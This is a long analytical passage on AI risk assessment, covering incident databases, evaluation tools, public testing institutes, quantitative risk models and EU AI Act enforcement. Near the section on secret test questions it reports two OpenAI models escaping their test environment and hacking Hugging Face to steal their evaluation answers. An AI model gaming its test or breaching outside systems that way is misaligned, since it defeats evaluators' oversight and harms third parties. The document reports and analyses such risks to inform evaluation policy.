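The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports of the same event into a single incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a monitor in 2023 that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI. The software can cover far more stories than human editors can, but nobody checks each one as closely.

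These records are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, and a provider would have trouble calling a harm unforeseeable if a public database already described three similar cases.

AI incident databases built from news reports are poor evidence of how often a harm happens. Suppose that in one year hiring programs wrongly reject 10,000 people and driverless cars injure 50. If journalists report one in 1,000 of the rejections and four in five of the injuries, the database will contain 10 rejections and 40 injuries. Injuries will look four times as common as wrongful rejections, when in fact there were 200 times as many rejections.

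Trends can mislead for a similar reason. If recorded incidents double while AI use triples, the rate of harm per use has fallen by a third. Aviation regulators can calculate such a rate by dividing accidents by flight-hours, but Ziosi and colleagues found that data on where and how people use AI models are limited, and that researchers often have to reconstruct them from surveys and voluntary reports. The total also depends on what counts as one incident, since a single chatbot failure can produce dozens of articles.

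Harm that victims cannot see may stay out of the news for years. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal became national news long after parents had begun repaying money they did not owe, and rejected job applicants seldom learn that a program ranked them. An assessor who finds no record of a harm should therefore not conclude that it is rare. Ziosi and colleagues note that the voluntary databases resemble those in aviation and cybersecurity, but that they do not work together easily and no one is required to take part. The EU's compulsory incident reports should eventually fill some gaps, at least for harms that companies recognise.

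### One evaluation in Inspect

Assessors can use lists and records to decide what to test for, but they need software to run the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops *Inspect*, a free program for evaluating models, with its partner Meridian Labs. Inspect includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations and works with models from more than 20 providers.

One example in the documentation tests hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer.

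| Stage | What happens | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The tester loads a set of challenges, each with instructions and files | The model may have seen the solutions in training |
| Model run | The model types commands on an isolated computer, reads the output and decides what to do next | The limits in the example are three attempts and 30 messages |
| Scoring | The software passes the model if its answer contains the hidden text | A model that nearly succeeds gets nothing |
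| Report | A viewer shows the results and the full record of each run | People may read the score and skip the records |

Ziosi and colleagues warn that tests often underestimate what a model can do because testers give it fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than its future users will have. For example, a model that fails once may succeed on a later attempt.

As with the paired CVs, the final score needs a margin of error. The records can also change how the score should be interpreted, because a model that refuses to hack gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how. Only the first would become dangerous if somebody removed its safeguards.

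Some answers have no single correct wording. In another of the UK AI Security Institute's examples, the tester asks a model how to store passwords securely, and a grader model judges whether the reply matches the reference answer. By default, the tested model grades its own reply, although the tester can name a different grader. Self-grading is convenient for trying out a new test but is a weak basis for a safety decision.

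Because Inspect is open source, outsiders can rerun a developer's published test with the same settings and check whether they get the same result. People still have to decide which tests to run and what score is good enough.

### COMPL-AI and AILuminate

In October 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published COMPL-AI, which translates the broad requirements of the AI Act into 18 technical ones and tests models against them with 27 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Its six principles are close to the requirements in ALTAI, the EU's earlier list of questions. But ALTAI asks whether a company has a process for avoiding bias, while COMPL-AI measures how biased a model's answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

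The first results covered 12 models and showed weaknesses in robustness, safety and fairness. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 on discriminatory output. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures don't measure the models on sale today.

COMPL-AI's method matters more than its old scores, but it has weaknesses as a test of legal compliance. It averages results across requirements, so a model with perfect scores on 17 requirements and zero on the eighteenth would get 0.94, even though a company cannot make up for breaking one legal duty by doing well on the others. The Act does not set a passing score for any of these benchmarks, so a score of 0.46 is a warning but does not establish a violation. COMPL-AI also tests models, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to whole systems. A hiring program built on a high-scoring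 model could still discriminate because of the employer's data.

MLCommons, a consortium whose members include large AI companies and universities, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. Testers send a chatbot about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. Other AI models check whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules.

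A chatbot gets the top grade, Excellent, if it breaks the rules in fewer than 0.1 percent of its replies. The four lower grades depend on how its rate of violations compares with that of a reference based on smaller, openly available models. A chatbot is graded Good if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. For example, if the reference broke the rules in 2 percent of replies, a chatbot that broke them in 360 of 12,000 replies, or 3 percent, would still be graded Good.

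Buyers can understand a grade more easily than a table of percentages, and a developer can't choose the questions. But a grade relative to other models depends on the baseline, as do the marginal risk assessments that Ziosi and colleagues criticise. The first version used only single messages, so it did not measure what a chatbot does after an hour of conversation or when it can act on a user's computer.

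### Consulting the people affected

Neither benchmark includes contact with the people a system might harm, and rights organisations have tried to add it. The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote a guide to the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 of the AI Act requires of some deployers. Article 27 lists what the assessment must contain but gives little help with how to judge the severity of a harm or whom to ask about it. The guide treats consultation as part of the assessment.

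A city council considering the ranking program might learn of the parental leave problem from a few meetings with women returning to work. The company in the earlier example found the problem only after applicants had lost interviews.

Consultation is weakest when the people harmed have no organisation to represent them or no time to attend. Small groups may need to be paid for their work, and a council that consults them after signing the contract has little room to act on their answers. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software, so there is little practice yet by which to judge the guide.

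### Three public testing bodies

Testing the most capable models requires specialists, computing power and access to the models. The UK AI Security Institute has the most resources of the three main public bodies. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the total at roughly 100 employees, which probably leaves out some of these people. Developers give the institute access to leading models before release, but this depends on their agreement.

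The American counterpart is much smaller. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, its whole budget would pay for 50 people. In September, NIST (2026) noted that the team that assesses the most capable models was not hiring.

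CAISI has also had trouble keeping directors. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent organisation, has since filled in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

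The centre's mandate contains a conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tasks it with testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An alarming finding about an American model could help foreign governments argue for such regulation.

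ABC News also reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems had ceased. However, the centre still publishes some documents. NIST lists a recent CAISSI document on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. These documents offer guidance on testing, which cannot replace test results.

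Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet tell what the centre would need.

The EU has the strongest legal powers and a small team to use them. The unit in the Commission's AI Office that evaluates the most capable models has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people, who may be mostly the same people or partly different ones. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned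 the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

### Whether developers change anything

Developers have provided the clearest evidence that outside tests change products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that testers from the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them.

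In both cases outsiders found a specific fault and the company fixed it, which is better evidence than a general statement of cooperation. But companies have a reason to publicise the faults they fixed, and outsiders can't tell how many findings the companies ignored.

The British evidence is broader and harder to interpret. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards are improving and that the institute works with companies to strengthen them. The institute may have contributed to the improvement, but developers also have commercial and legal reasons to make their models harder to abuse. The Star reports that the institute has still found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Testers got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

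Most of the evidence for the other tools shows that people use them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website visitors. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, based its own set of controls partly on the initiative's repository, and the nonprofit Partnership on AI uses the repository's categories to sort real incidents. None of this shows that a company delayed or redesigned a product because of an entry in the repository. Ziosi and colleagues cite field studies of how AI affects its users that later informed developers' safety procedures, but they find little agreement on how developers should act on outsiders' results.

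Developers could supply better evidence with little extra work. With each release, a company could publish which outside bodies tested the model, what they found and what the company changed in response. It could also list the findings it rejected and explain why.

### Access to models

An outside tester who can only send a model prompts and read its replies will miss some risks. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which such tests found fewer risks than tests with deeper access. A tester with access to the model's internal workings could look for signs that it was hiding an ability, and one with access to the training data could check whether the model had already seen the test questions.

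Developers have a serious reason to refuse to give testers copies of their models. A thief who stole the files from a tester's computer could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. One proposal, known as structured access, ties the depth of access to the level of risk. Testers would query the model over the internet for low risks and examine it inside a secure facility for high risks. This seems a reasonable compromise, but testers and developers still disagree about how much access is enough and who should decide.

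The dispute affects even governments. The Next Web reports that in the months before August 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some of the most capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office has since gained the legal power to demand access. The British and American bodies still depend on developers' consent, so a company could stop cooperating after an embarrassing result.

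### Who pays and who chooses the test

Many assessments that companies call external are only partly so. Ziosi and colleagues describe studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined what to examine, and could sometimes stop bad results from being published. Such arrangements favour quick tests that produce numbers over slower research into how a system affects people. A bias audit might take two weeks, while interviews with rejected applicants could take months.

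The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal body to accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. Participating companies would finance the system through fees. Auditors would have less reason to please developers, because they would not lose the next contract over a harsh report.

The proposal's main weakness is that joining would be voluntary, so a careful developer might join to reassure its customers while a careless one stayed out. The statement that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies and the vendors they select is also too strong, since government bodies test some models too. But the British and American bodies need the developer's permission, so the proposal is largely right that companies control the process.

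Ziosi and colleagues list other remedies, including pooled funding, rotating auditors and a legal right to publish critical findings. Each has drawbacks. Rotating auditors, for instance, keeps them from growing too friendly with a company but wastes what they have learned about its systems. Only a few organisations have the expertise and computing power to do the work, so a rule that excluded everyone with ties to the industry might leave nobody qualified.

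Public money does not always remove those ties. In October 2026 Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks, built with CAISSI to help government agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. Its specialists may well write better questions than the government could alone, but someone without a stake in the results should check those questions.

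#### Legal protection for testers

Independent researchers often test a model without an agreement with its developer. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, they have to ask it for that help, which may break the developer's terms of use and looks just like abuse. The developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue them.

Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for a safe harbour, in which companies promise not to punish people who test their systems in good faith. Developers can object that criminals would claim to be researchers, but they could reduce that risk by requiring testers to register, limit what they extract and report flaws privately before publishing them. Registration would also show developers which accounts belong to testers, and they could then treat testers differently from ordinary users.

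### Keeping some questions secret

Public tests lose their value as models learn the answers. A model may pick them up from the internet during training, or a developer may train it on similar questions to raise its score. MLCommons therefore published about half of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts for practice and kept the other half for official grading. If a chatbot broke the rules in 0.5 percent of its replies to the public prompts but 3 percent of its replies to the hidden ones, its developer had probably tuned it to the public set. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST has also started an evaluation programme that grades models on data it does not release.

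Some questions are also too dangerous to publish. For example, readers might learn something about making a chemical weapon from a good test of whether a model can help make one.

Secret tests face an objection similar to the one raised against SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system. If a regulator withdrew a model for failing a secret test, the developer could not check whether the questions were fair or the reference answers correct. Publishing the method and a sample of questions answers part of this objection, and an independent reviewer could examine the rest of the test in confidence.

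Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because the developer can record them when a tester sends them to a model on the developer's computers. Ziosi and colleagues write that the need to protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions is largely unexplored, although researchers have proposed encrypted tests and secure facilities.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were being tested, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of their test environment through an unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web, they did it to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Testers now have to keep the answers on systems that the model can't reach, which becomes harder as models get better at finding flaws.

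## 2025 to 2026: attempts to put probabilities on AI risk

In tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of disguised harmful requests, but OpenAI did not estimate how much damage these failures might do. Capability thresholds don't require such an estimate, because they describe what a model can do. The damage also depends on how many criminals use the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

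Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, have developed a method for estimating harm from AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous capability is only a source of risk, so a developer that measures only capabilities can't show how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they reduce it enough. The method is meant to produce statements such as "there is a 10 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which a regulator could compare with a limit.

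### Frequency, probability and harm

The method uses three kinds of parameter: how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. Multiplying them gives the expected harm, which is the average over many years.

In an invented example, criminal gangs attack a region's dental clinics with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gangs make 50 attempts a year, 4 percent succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is 50 × 0.04 × $2 million, or $4 million a year. With help from AI, the gangs make 80 attempts and 6 percent succeed, which raises the expected harm to $9.6 million.

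| Effect of AI | Attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4% | $2 million | $4.0 million |
| More attempts only | 80 | 4% | $2 million | $6.4 million |
| More success only | 50 | 6% | $2 million | $6.0 million |
| Both | 80 | 6% | $2 million | $9.6 million |

AI adds $5.6 million in total. An analyst who looked only at whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed would count $2 million of this.

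In practice, nobody would know that the success rate with AI was exactly 6 percent. If it could be from 3 to 12 percent, the expected harm could be from $4.8 million to $19.2 million. If the number of attempts could also be from 60 to 120 and the cost of each success from $1 million to $5 million, the expected harm could range from $1.8 million to $72 million.

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input from its range, choosing likelier values more often. It multiplies the three values and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of results above $10 million is the estimated probability that the expected harm exceeds $10 million.

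### The six steps

Analysts first choose which scenarios to model. A cyberattack scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues use categories that allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of scenarios that are realistic, have happened often or would change most with AI.

In the second step, they break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. They split frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI could attract new criminals as well as speed up existing ones. They split success into the stages of an attack. For example, a gang might have a 25 percent chance of getting into a clinic's network through a fraudulent email and a 20 percent chance through a software flaw. Either is enough, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80), or 40 percent. If the gang then has a 50 percent chance of spreading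 through the network and a 20 percent chance of locking the files, the attack succeeds 4 percent of the time. If AI raised only the last figure, to 30 percent, the total would rise to 6 percent, and defenders would know which stage to strengthen.

The third step uses crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk without AI. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

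Fourth, the analysts choose indicators of what an AI model can do. They mostly use benchmarks, because there are too few reports of real attacks that used AI. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the attack, is well regarded by researchers, and is hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks.

In the fifth step, experts consider about five benchmark tasks, from easy to hard. For each one, they estimate how likely a gang would be to complete a given stage of the attack if that task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them individually, a procedure known as a Delphi study. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

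Finally, the analysts arrange the events in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which probabilities depend on which others, and combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. When a new AI model comes out, they can enter its benchmark scores and update the estimate of harm without consulting the experts again.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measured harm in dollars and assumed that attackers could use the AI without safeguards.

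The researchers based their estimates on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. For each scenario, they compared the risk without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

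The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, but only nine agreed to take part. The nine assessed a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which required up to 50 estimates from each person in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by having the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the role of each of five invented professionals. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

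In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It increased most for email fraud by amateurs, because AI can write personalised messages and gather information about victims. The hypothetical AI raised the estimates further. AI led to more attacks in some scenarios, and to more success or more damage in others.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction arose because they often gave narrower uncertainty ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. The estimated risk could therefore fall even where AI made no difference to attackers.

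The human and simulated experts both assessed one scenario. Their probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded when the figures were multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased total harm sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. If the humans were closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

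The human estimates had problems too. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they had ignored the original figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

One of the benchmarks, Cybench, also became outdated within months. The best model in the study solved 55 percent of it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report that the leading score was about 93 percent by July 2026, and they rejected Cybench as an indicator for that reason. When models solve nearly all of a benchmark, analysts need a harder one and have to ask the experts again.

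### Turning an estimate into a limit

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power compare such estimates with numerical limits. The American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so manufacturers have to rely partly on calculations.

An AI regulator could use a similar procedure. Suppose it decides that a new model may add at most $10 million a year to the harm from ransomware in a region, and that attacks on dental clinics make up a tenth of that harm. The clinics' share of the limit is then $1 million. In the example AI adds $5.6 million, so the developer would have to show that its safeguards prevent at least 82 percent of the added harm. The developer would know this target in advance, but a refusal rate above 82 percent would not be enough to show that it had met the target,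 because criminals can repeat a request or switch to another model.

Anterola and colleagues tried to connect companies' capability thresholds with expected harm. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have with unrestricted access. This implies that unrestricted access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year.

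Anterola and colleagues stress that these figures are only illustrative, because they chose many of the inputs themselves. If cybercrime costs $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the permitted access rises from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. They took their $1 billion limit from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, but their estimate adds up a year of attacks. A thousand attacks costing $1 million each would reach the limit, even though none would be catastrophic on its own. They found too little evidence to calculate a number for biological weapons.

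Anterola and colleagues propose a lowest trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, even occasionally, under fixed test conditions. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The trigger is still a capability threshold, but it would be the same for every company and outsiders could check it.

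#### Who would choose the limit

Experts can estimate the harm, but how much of it is acceptable is a political choice. As with the CV-ranking program, the developer would not bear most of the harm.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, argues that acceptable failure rates should be set through public deliberation, not by engineers or by companies certifying themselves. According to the paper, no major jurisdiction has done this for high-risk AI. Doing so would be especially difficult in fields such as emergency medicine, where people have relied on human instinct and never agreed on a tolerable error rate.

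SB 53 defines numerically how severe a catastrophe is, but not what probability of one is tolerable. Companies have not specified that probability either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' policies against 65 criteria, including whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. The scores were low overall.

A regulator could also set two limits instead of one. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries that treats risks above the upper limit as intolerable and those below the lower limit as negligible, and requires companies to reduce anything in between as far as reasonably practicable. This would suit AI better than a single limit, because estimates that can be wrong by a factor of ten are too imprecise to distinguish $9 million from $11 million.

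### No record of failures

Researchers can't check most models of AI catastrophe against past events, as insurers can with models of flood risk, because the catastrophes haven't happened. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that waiting for disasters in order to validate the models would defeat their purpose. Their report draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

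Analysts can still test parts of a risk model with uplift studies, in which researchers give some volunteers access to AI, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do at a task. If experts predicted that AI would raise success at one stage of an attack from 20 to 30 percent, such a study could show whether they were roughly right. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift studies begin, so that they can't adjust the predictions afterwards.

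Some predictions can also be compared with real crime. One of the analysts' models predicts that ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it didn't appear, the analysts would have to revise the model. Changes in defences and other AI models would confound the comparison, and as more criminals adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

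These tests work best for common harms. A study with volunteers can't measure how many people would try to start a pandemic, so the most important estimates are the hardest to check.

### Attackers who adapt

Criminals, unlike reactor valves, can respond to a published safety analysis. If the dental clinics improved their defences, the gangs might attack schools instead. A model limited to clinics would then show less risk even though the harm had only moved to schools. Murray and colleagues left improved defences out of their nine models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

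The simplest remedy is to update the risk models often. Workshop participants generally preferred updating them when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, rather than only at fixed intervals. But they doubted that the few people who build risk models could keep up.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to model the causes of a whole class of threat and the defences against it, instead of following one attack from start to finish. The resulting probability could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Analysts could simulate each side's decisions instead, but they would need many more assumptions.

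### False precision

More detail can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. Many models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If experts overestimate the probability of each of three stages by 25 percent for the same reason, the final result is 95 percent too high. With ten stages, it is more than nine times the correct value. Modelling the connections between inputs takes a lot of work, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45.

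Rare disasters are another source of error. In the example, the gangs using AI succeed about 4.8 times a year and cause $2 million in harm each time. If one success in a thousand spread to hospitals across the country and cost $5 billion, it would add $24 million a year to the expected harm, more than twice as much as all the ordinary attacks together. An expert asked for a typical cost would probably leave this possibility out. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total risk where such extremes matter.

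The risk models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may be lower bounds. This makes the estimates less useful for deciding whether to release an AI model. A lower bound above the risk limit is a good reason not to release the model, but one below the limit doesn't show that the model is safe.

One reply is that verbal ratings are just as uncertain, but the uncertainty is harder to see. Two experts can agree that AI "significantly" increases a risk when one means a 20 percent increase and the other means a tenfold increase. If they gave numbers, the disagreement would be visible, and later evidence could show whose estimate was closer.

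Another reply is that rough numbers are still useful for ranking safeguards. In the clinic example, a measure that halves the number of attempts reduces the expected harm from $9.6 million to $4.8 million, while one that lowers the success rate from 6 to 4 percent reduces it to $6.4 million. If each attack actually costs $20 million, all these figures are ten times too low, but the first measure is still better. The workshop report recommends building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and relying most on the conclusions they share. This is a good argument for using the models to choose safeguards, but a weaker one for using them to apply acceptance criteria, which depend on the size of the number.

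### Harm that has no common unit

Murray and colleagues could add up the harm from cyberattacks because they measured it all in dollars. Other harms are harder to combine. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, covered ten areas of harm, including injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The researchers acknowledged that comparing these areas involves questions such as how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression.

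They dealt with this by describing five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the different kinds of harm. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the levels, for example 60 on "minor", 30 on "substantial" and 10 on "severe". This recorded uncertainty without converting everything into money, but someone still had to decide which kinds of harm belonged at the same level.

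A common unit can hide how harms are weighted. To express the CV-ranking program's discrimination in dollars, testers would have to put a price on a lost interview. If they used lost wages, discrimination against warehouse workers would count for less than discrimination against lawyers. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or labour-market effects.

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm. It could measure financial damage in dollars and discrimination by the difference in failure rates between groups, and leave violations of absolute rights out of the calculation.

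### Who should build and check the models

Some workshop participants thought that developers should produce at least the basic risk models and that outside evaluators should then challenge or extend them with independent information. Participants also warned against letting one organisation advise a developer and later audit it.

Independent checking matters more when AI models simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues say that using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is circular, since a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. They accept the technique because human experts are scarce and expensive, but call for validation and human oversight.

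Outsiders also need to see enough of a model to criticise it. But a detailed account of how AI could help an attack might help attackers too, so participants suggested publishing the general findings and giving the scenarios and figures only to trusted technical bodies.

The workshop also considered an international body, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would compare models from many independent groups and publish a common assessment. Participants noted that governments with an interest in low estimates have pressured the climate panel. AI developers and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to press for low estimates of AI risk.

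## 2025 to December 2026: the EU bans in force, and the first addition to them

The eight bans in Article 5 of the AI Act do not depend on any estimate of expected harm. Companies and public bodies have had to obey them since 2 February 2025. In July 2026 legislators added two more bans, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. By then, authorities had announced very few cases under the original eight, and the European Commission had only just finished its first review of the list.

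### When the fines and the supervision began

Many accounts date the Act's fines from August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates enforcement from August 2026. Both dates come from Article 113 of the Act, under which different chapters begin to apply at different times.

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
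| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on fines, and the duty of each country to name its authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The chapter on market surveillance, with powers to investigate companies and remove products |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Act provided for fines, but its powers of investigation did not yet apply. An authority could act in that year only if national law already gave it such powers. Denmark passed such a law in May 2025, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that the law so far covers only the enforcement of the bans. Other countries were slower, and in May 2026 the European Commission reported that governments were still choosing their authorities.

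According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, people harmed by a banned practice could ask a national court for an injunction as soon as the bans applied, without waiting for an authority to act.

The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, including the police forces and welfare agencies that some of the bans mainly concern.

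Several authorities can share supervision of the bans within one country. In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises five of them, including those on manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition, while the data protection authority supervises the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. The agency's main guidance on Article 5 of the AI Act, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, describes this division.

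The 2026 amendments put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group and of systems that form part of the biggest online platforms and search engines. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office can inspect a company's premises, make the company's promises legally binding and fine it. A national authority that suspects one of these companies can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

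### The first cases

In September 2026 the Danish agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Telemarketing is an obvious industry to inspect, because its staff talk all day and software can infer emotions from their voices. Inspectors have to find out whose voice the software analyses, because the ban on inferring emotions protects employees but not customers.

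The ban appears not to have ended such sales. In April, over a year after the ban began to apply, Scott (2026) warned in *EU AI Act Shock* that suppliers were pitching "agent wellbeing" dashboards that read call-centre workers' emotional state from voice data. A trade columnist's warning is weak evidence of how common these products are.

Italy's first case concerned written messages. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, offers employers a plug-in for the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams. Workers choose whether to switch it on. For those who do, it reads their messages and estimates from the wording how stressed they are. Employers can see a weekly report on the combined results if at least ten workers use the plug-in.

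The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, inspected the company in June 2025 after press reports about the product, and issued a formal warning but no fine on 14 May 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The Garante found too little evidence that Myndoor had already broken the law, because only one employer had ever received a report and that employer had no additional information that would let it identify individual workers. But it concluded that future reports would probably break the law, and told the company to prevent employers from accessing the data, even indirectly.

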